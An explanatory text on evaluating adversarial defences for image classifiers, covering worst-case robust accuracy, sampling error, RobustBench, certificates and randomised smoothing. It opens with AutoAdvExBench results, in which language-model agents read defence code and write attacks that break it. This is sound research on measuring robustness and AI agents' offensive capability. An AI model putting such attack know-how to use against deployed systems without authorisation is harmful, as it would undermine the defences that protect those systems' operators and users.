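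An agent built on a language model can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this. It contains 51 implementations of image defences from 46 research papers, and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. It succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

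The table combines figures from the first version of the paper, in March 2025, with those that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported in the conference version that July:

| Agent | Research defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

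The exercises implement real defences from the literature in easy-to-read code, so the gap between the columns mostly reflects the difficulty of working with research code. In the March tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library.

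Obfuscated gradients caused a different kind of failure. In some cases, the agent had working code and nonzero gradients, but following the gradients did not lead to adversarial examples, and the agent never correctly identified a fix. One agent handled a non-differentiable operation by making up a gradient equal to the sum of the input pixels, which let the attack run but gave it no useful direction.

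Even a perfect attacker would probably score less than 100%, because some adversarially trained networks really keep more than half their clean accuracy at the benchmark's CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. A successful attack also doesn't necessarily refute the published defence, because Carlini, Rando and colleagues may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings. Published attacks on some of the defences could have been in the models' training data. This probably didn't inflate the March results much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

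No later results for agents attacking image defences seem to be public. Language models have become much better at long programming tasks since mid-2025, so current agents can probably break more of these defences than the table shows.

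## Stating what the test shows

After the last attack, the evaluator has a robust accuracy to report, such as 60%. Other people can use this figure only if they know which images, perturbations and attackers it covers, how precise it is, and how much of it comes from the transformation.

### A claim that others can test

"Our compression defence is 60% robust on CIFAR-10" is not a testable claim, because it sets no limit on the attacker. A testable version needs these parts:

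| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Norm and budget | L-infinity, 8/255, measured on the image before compression |
| Attacker's knowledge | The compressor, the classifier and the distribution of any random numbers, but not their values |
| Randomness | Average accuracy over ten runs per image |
| Clean accuracy | 90%, counted in the same way |
| Claim | At least 60% accuracy under every permitted perturbation |

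The budget has to apply to the image before it is transformed. With 3-bit rounding, a change of 8 colour levels can become a change of 36, so a budget measured after the rounding would exclude attacks that the claim should cover. The exact budget also matters, and RobustBench marks the CIFAR-10 entries that used 0.031 instead of 8/255, even though 0.031 is about 7.9/255.

The choice of images can affect the result far more. Xie and colleagues attacked the five top-ranked ImageNet models on a million captioned pictures from the web. These pictures had no class labels, so an attack counted as a success if it changed the model's answer. By this measure, robustness fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on the web pictures, and the ranking of the models changed. Some of that fall may be because a web picture need not show any of the 1,000 classes, in which case the model's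 answer may be easy to change. Still, a claim about ImageNet test images doesn't carry over to photographs in general.

Saying that a defence keeps "at least 60%" accuracy is a claim about every possible attack, while "our attacks left 62%" describes only the attacks that were run. A write-up should give both, with the attack settings. RobustBench lists similar figures separately. The record that Croce and colleagues give as an example for new entries includes a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy (85.34%), the robust accuracy its inventors reported (58%) and its accuracy under AutoAttack (53.42%). The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest accuracy measured under any attack.

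### The worst result for each image

Suppose two attacks with the same budget each leave five of ten images correctly labelled. A cross marks an error:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
| Worst of the two | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 20% |

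An image counts as broken if either attack succeeds, so the right figure is 20%. The two totals alone are compatible with any figure from 0% to 50%, so the evaluator has to record which images each attack broke.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) repeats a criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over attacks. Averaging makes a defence look stronger when weak attacks are included. Adding a third attack that never succeeds would raise the average here from 50% to 67% but leave the worst-case figure at 20%.

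The combined figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. AutoAttack's four attacks together left the k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.50% accuracy, and RobustBench now lists 7.40%, mostly because of 30 restarts of Square Attack.

### Sampling error and noisy runs

If a system has a true accuracy of p under a given attack, its measured accuracy on n random images has a standard error of

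$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 3 points either way. The interval extends about 1 point either way with 10,000 images, and more than 4 points with 512, a common number in tests of purifiers.

Croce and colleagues' RobustBench tutorial gives an accidental example with only 50 CIFAR-10 images. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks left a network with 52% accuracy on those images, while all four leave it with 59.53% on the full test set. Accuracy was lower with fewer attacks because the 50 images happened to be harder than average. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

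Comparing two defences on the same images is more precise than comparing them on separate samples, because only the images on which they differ affect the result. Suppose one defence succeeds where the other fails on 40 of 1,000 images, and the reverse happens on 20. The difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 images, the margin would be over 4 points, too wide for a 2-point difference to be meaningful.

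The margin of error doesn't include the error from a weak attack, which always makes the system look more robust than it is. A system measured at 50% robust accuracy, give or take 3 points, can have a true robust accuracy of zero.

Taking the worst result for each image also understates the accuracy of a random defence, because it selects for chance errors. Suppose a defence labels an image correctly on 90% of runs under each of five attacks. If the evaluator runs each attack once and keeps the worst result, the expected accuracy is 0.9⁵, or 59%, although each attack alone would give 90%. Croce and Hein instead pick, for each image, the attack that does best on average over five runs. This reduces the bias, but doesn't remove it if the same runs also supply the final figure. With two equally good attacks, the expected accuracy would be about 83%. As before, the evaluator can remove the bias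 by measuring the chosen attack again on new draws.

Reporting only the best of several settings can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If a designer tests ten settings on the same 1,000 images, and each setting has a true accuracy of 50%, the best result would average about 52.4% if the sampling errors were independent. The bias is usually smaller because settings tested on the same images share much of their error. Choosing the setting on a separate set of images avoids the bias.

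### What the transformation adds

The accuracy of f(g(x)) includes any robustness that the classifier f has without g. Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the thirteen defences they studied fell to the accuracy of a baseline model, so these defences had added no robustness.

The most direct comparison attacks the same classifier with and without the addition. RobustBench has several such pairs. MeanSparse, for example, is an operation inside an already trained network that replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself. Like rounding, this discards small changes and leaves no useful slope. The last row concerns SODEF, the defence based on differential equations that Lee and Kim also attacked. The figures are robust accuracies at 8/255:

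| Addition | Network alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition seems to help by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but none helps under the best known attack. For MeanSparse, that attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For SODEF, it included adversarial images made on the network alone, which is the oblivious test described earlier. Bunzel's data gave the 75.28% in the first row as the highest figure for CIFAR-10, but under the best known attack that model scores lower than the network it was built on.

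If the classifier was retrained on transformed images, that training alone may have made it more robust, so the evaluator should also compare attacks on the retrained classifier with and without the transformation. Tramèr and colleagues used this comparison to trace most of ME-Net's remaining accuracy to its classifier. A retrained classifier may do badly on untransformed images even with no attack, so the comparison should include its clean accuracy with and without the transformation.

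Comparing the defence with an adversarially trained network shows whether the defence is worth using. The two should have similar architectures and comparable training data, since extra images raise both clean and robust accuracy. This comparison is particularly important for defences that include adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such defences, including ME-Net combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone.

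### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench's leading models in spring 2026 were:

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Mądry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 network scores 44.04%, so adversarial training has gained almost 30 points since. Part of that gain comes from more training data, as the leading CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

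Croce and colleagues' benchmark excludes most transformation defences. It does not accept classifiers that have zero gradients, use random numbers, or run an optimisation loop on each input. Each of Guo and colleagues' five transformations breaks at least one of these rules, as do the usual diffusion purifiers. The rules exist because such defences need tailored attacks, which are hard to standardise, and because a random system's robust accuracy also depends on how successful attacks are counted. Croce and colleagues add that these kinds of defences often only make gradient attacks harder, and say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test.

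A purifier's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence against it, but the figure its inventors report isn't comparable with the leaderboard's figures. The rules also don't exclude every misleading defence. A deterministic, differentiable front end such as the one Boytsov and colleagues trained would satisfy all three rules.

### Certificates as lower bounds

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires proofs, called certificates, that no permitted perturbation changes the label of a particular image. Exactly which images are robust is too hard to compute for large networks, so practical methods may fail to certify some robust images, but they never certify an image that isn't robust.

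One approach tracks the range of values that each unit in the network could take as the image varies within the budget. This gives an upper bound on the margin loss. If the bound is below zero, it certifies that no perturbation within the budget can cause an error. An image stays undecided if it can't be certified and no attack on it succeeds. In the ten-image table, if image 10 were certified but image 9 were not, the true robust accuracy would be either 10% or 20%.

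On two networks trained with certification in mind, a certificate and an attack nearly meet:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Proved | Under AutoAttack | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% | 40 of 10,000 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.32% | 93.96% | 64 of 10,000 |

The MNIST network also had the highest accuracy under attack of the MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. On CIFAR-10, certification came with low accuracy, and the network mislabels more than half the images even without an attack. For networks not trained for certification, the proved figure is often far below the true one.

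### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a random transformation defence that comes with a proof. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the class that the classifier f chooses most often:

$$F(x) = \arg\max_k \; \Pr[f(x + \eta) = k], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class has at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that F gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

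$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If $p_B$ is simply 1 − $p_A$, the radius is σΦ⁻¹($p_A$).

The simpler formula follows from finding the worst classifier compatible with $p_A$. This turns out to be one with a flat boundary, which lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹($p_A$) from the image. If the attacker moves the image a distance r straight towards the boundary, the winning class's probability falls to

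$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half until r reaches R. For any other classifier with the same $p_A$, it stays above one half until r reaches at least R. The argument uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

With σ = 0.25, a class that is predicted for 90% of noisy copies has a radius of 0.32, and one predicted for 99% has a radius of 0.58. A radius of 0.5 requires 97.7%. The exact value of $p_A$ is unknown, so the evaluator estimates a lower limit from a sample of copies. Even if all 100,000 copies in a sample agree, that limit is about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. More noise can allow a larger certified radius but hides more of the image, and purifiers involve the same trade-off.

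An ordinary classifier is inaccurate on images with so much noise, so denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, puts a denoiser D between the noise and the classifier f. The proof still holds because f(D(·)) is itself a classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5 without retraining either network. The system closely resembles DiffPure, but its guarantee applies to the vote over many noisy copies, not to a single purified copy.

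That 71% is not comparable with the 59.68% on RobustBench because the two results use different norms. On a 224 by 224 image, an L2 certificate of 0.5 covers a uniform change of about a third of a colour level, whereas the leaderboard allows four levels. On CIFAR-10's smaller images, the same certificate covers 2.3 levels.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

One objection to all these figures is that real attackers rarely know every weight and need not respect a norm. Croce and colleagues' own tests show that robustness to small norm-bounded changes can be a poor guide to robustness to other changes. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained ones had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on average over many kinds of corruption. But someone who expects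 fog, stickers or rotated images needs to test for those changes.

The objection about knowledge has a different answer, because secrecy is an assumption about the defender's circumstances and not a property of the transformation. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know everything except the random numbers, and a defender who wants to assume less can say so and report a second figure. Räber and colleagues' most realistic compressor kept 57.36% of ImageNet images at 8/255 when the attacker ignored it, but only 6.46% on a smaller sample under their longest attack through it. About 50 points therefore depend on the attacker not accounting for the compressor. If an operator thinks there is one chance in four that the attacker will, the expected accuracy is

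$$0.75 \times 57.36\% + 0.25 \times 6.46\% \approx 44.6\%$$

and other readers can put in their own odds. They can't do this if the paper gives only the first figure.

The odds need to be justified. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' attack on one purifier usually also fooled systems that used other purifiers, so an attacker may only need to know that some transformation is probably in use, not which one.
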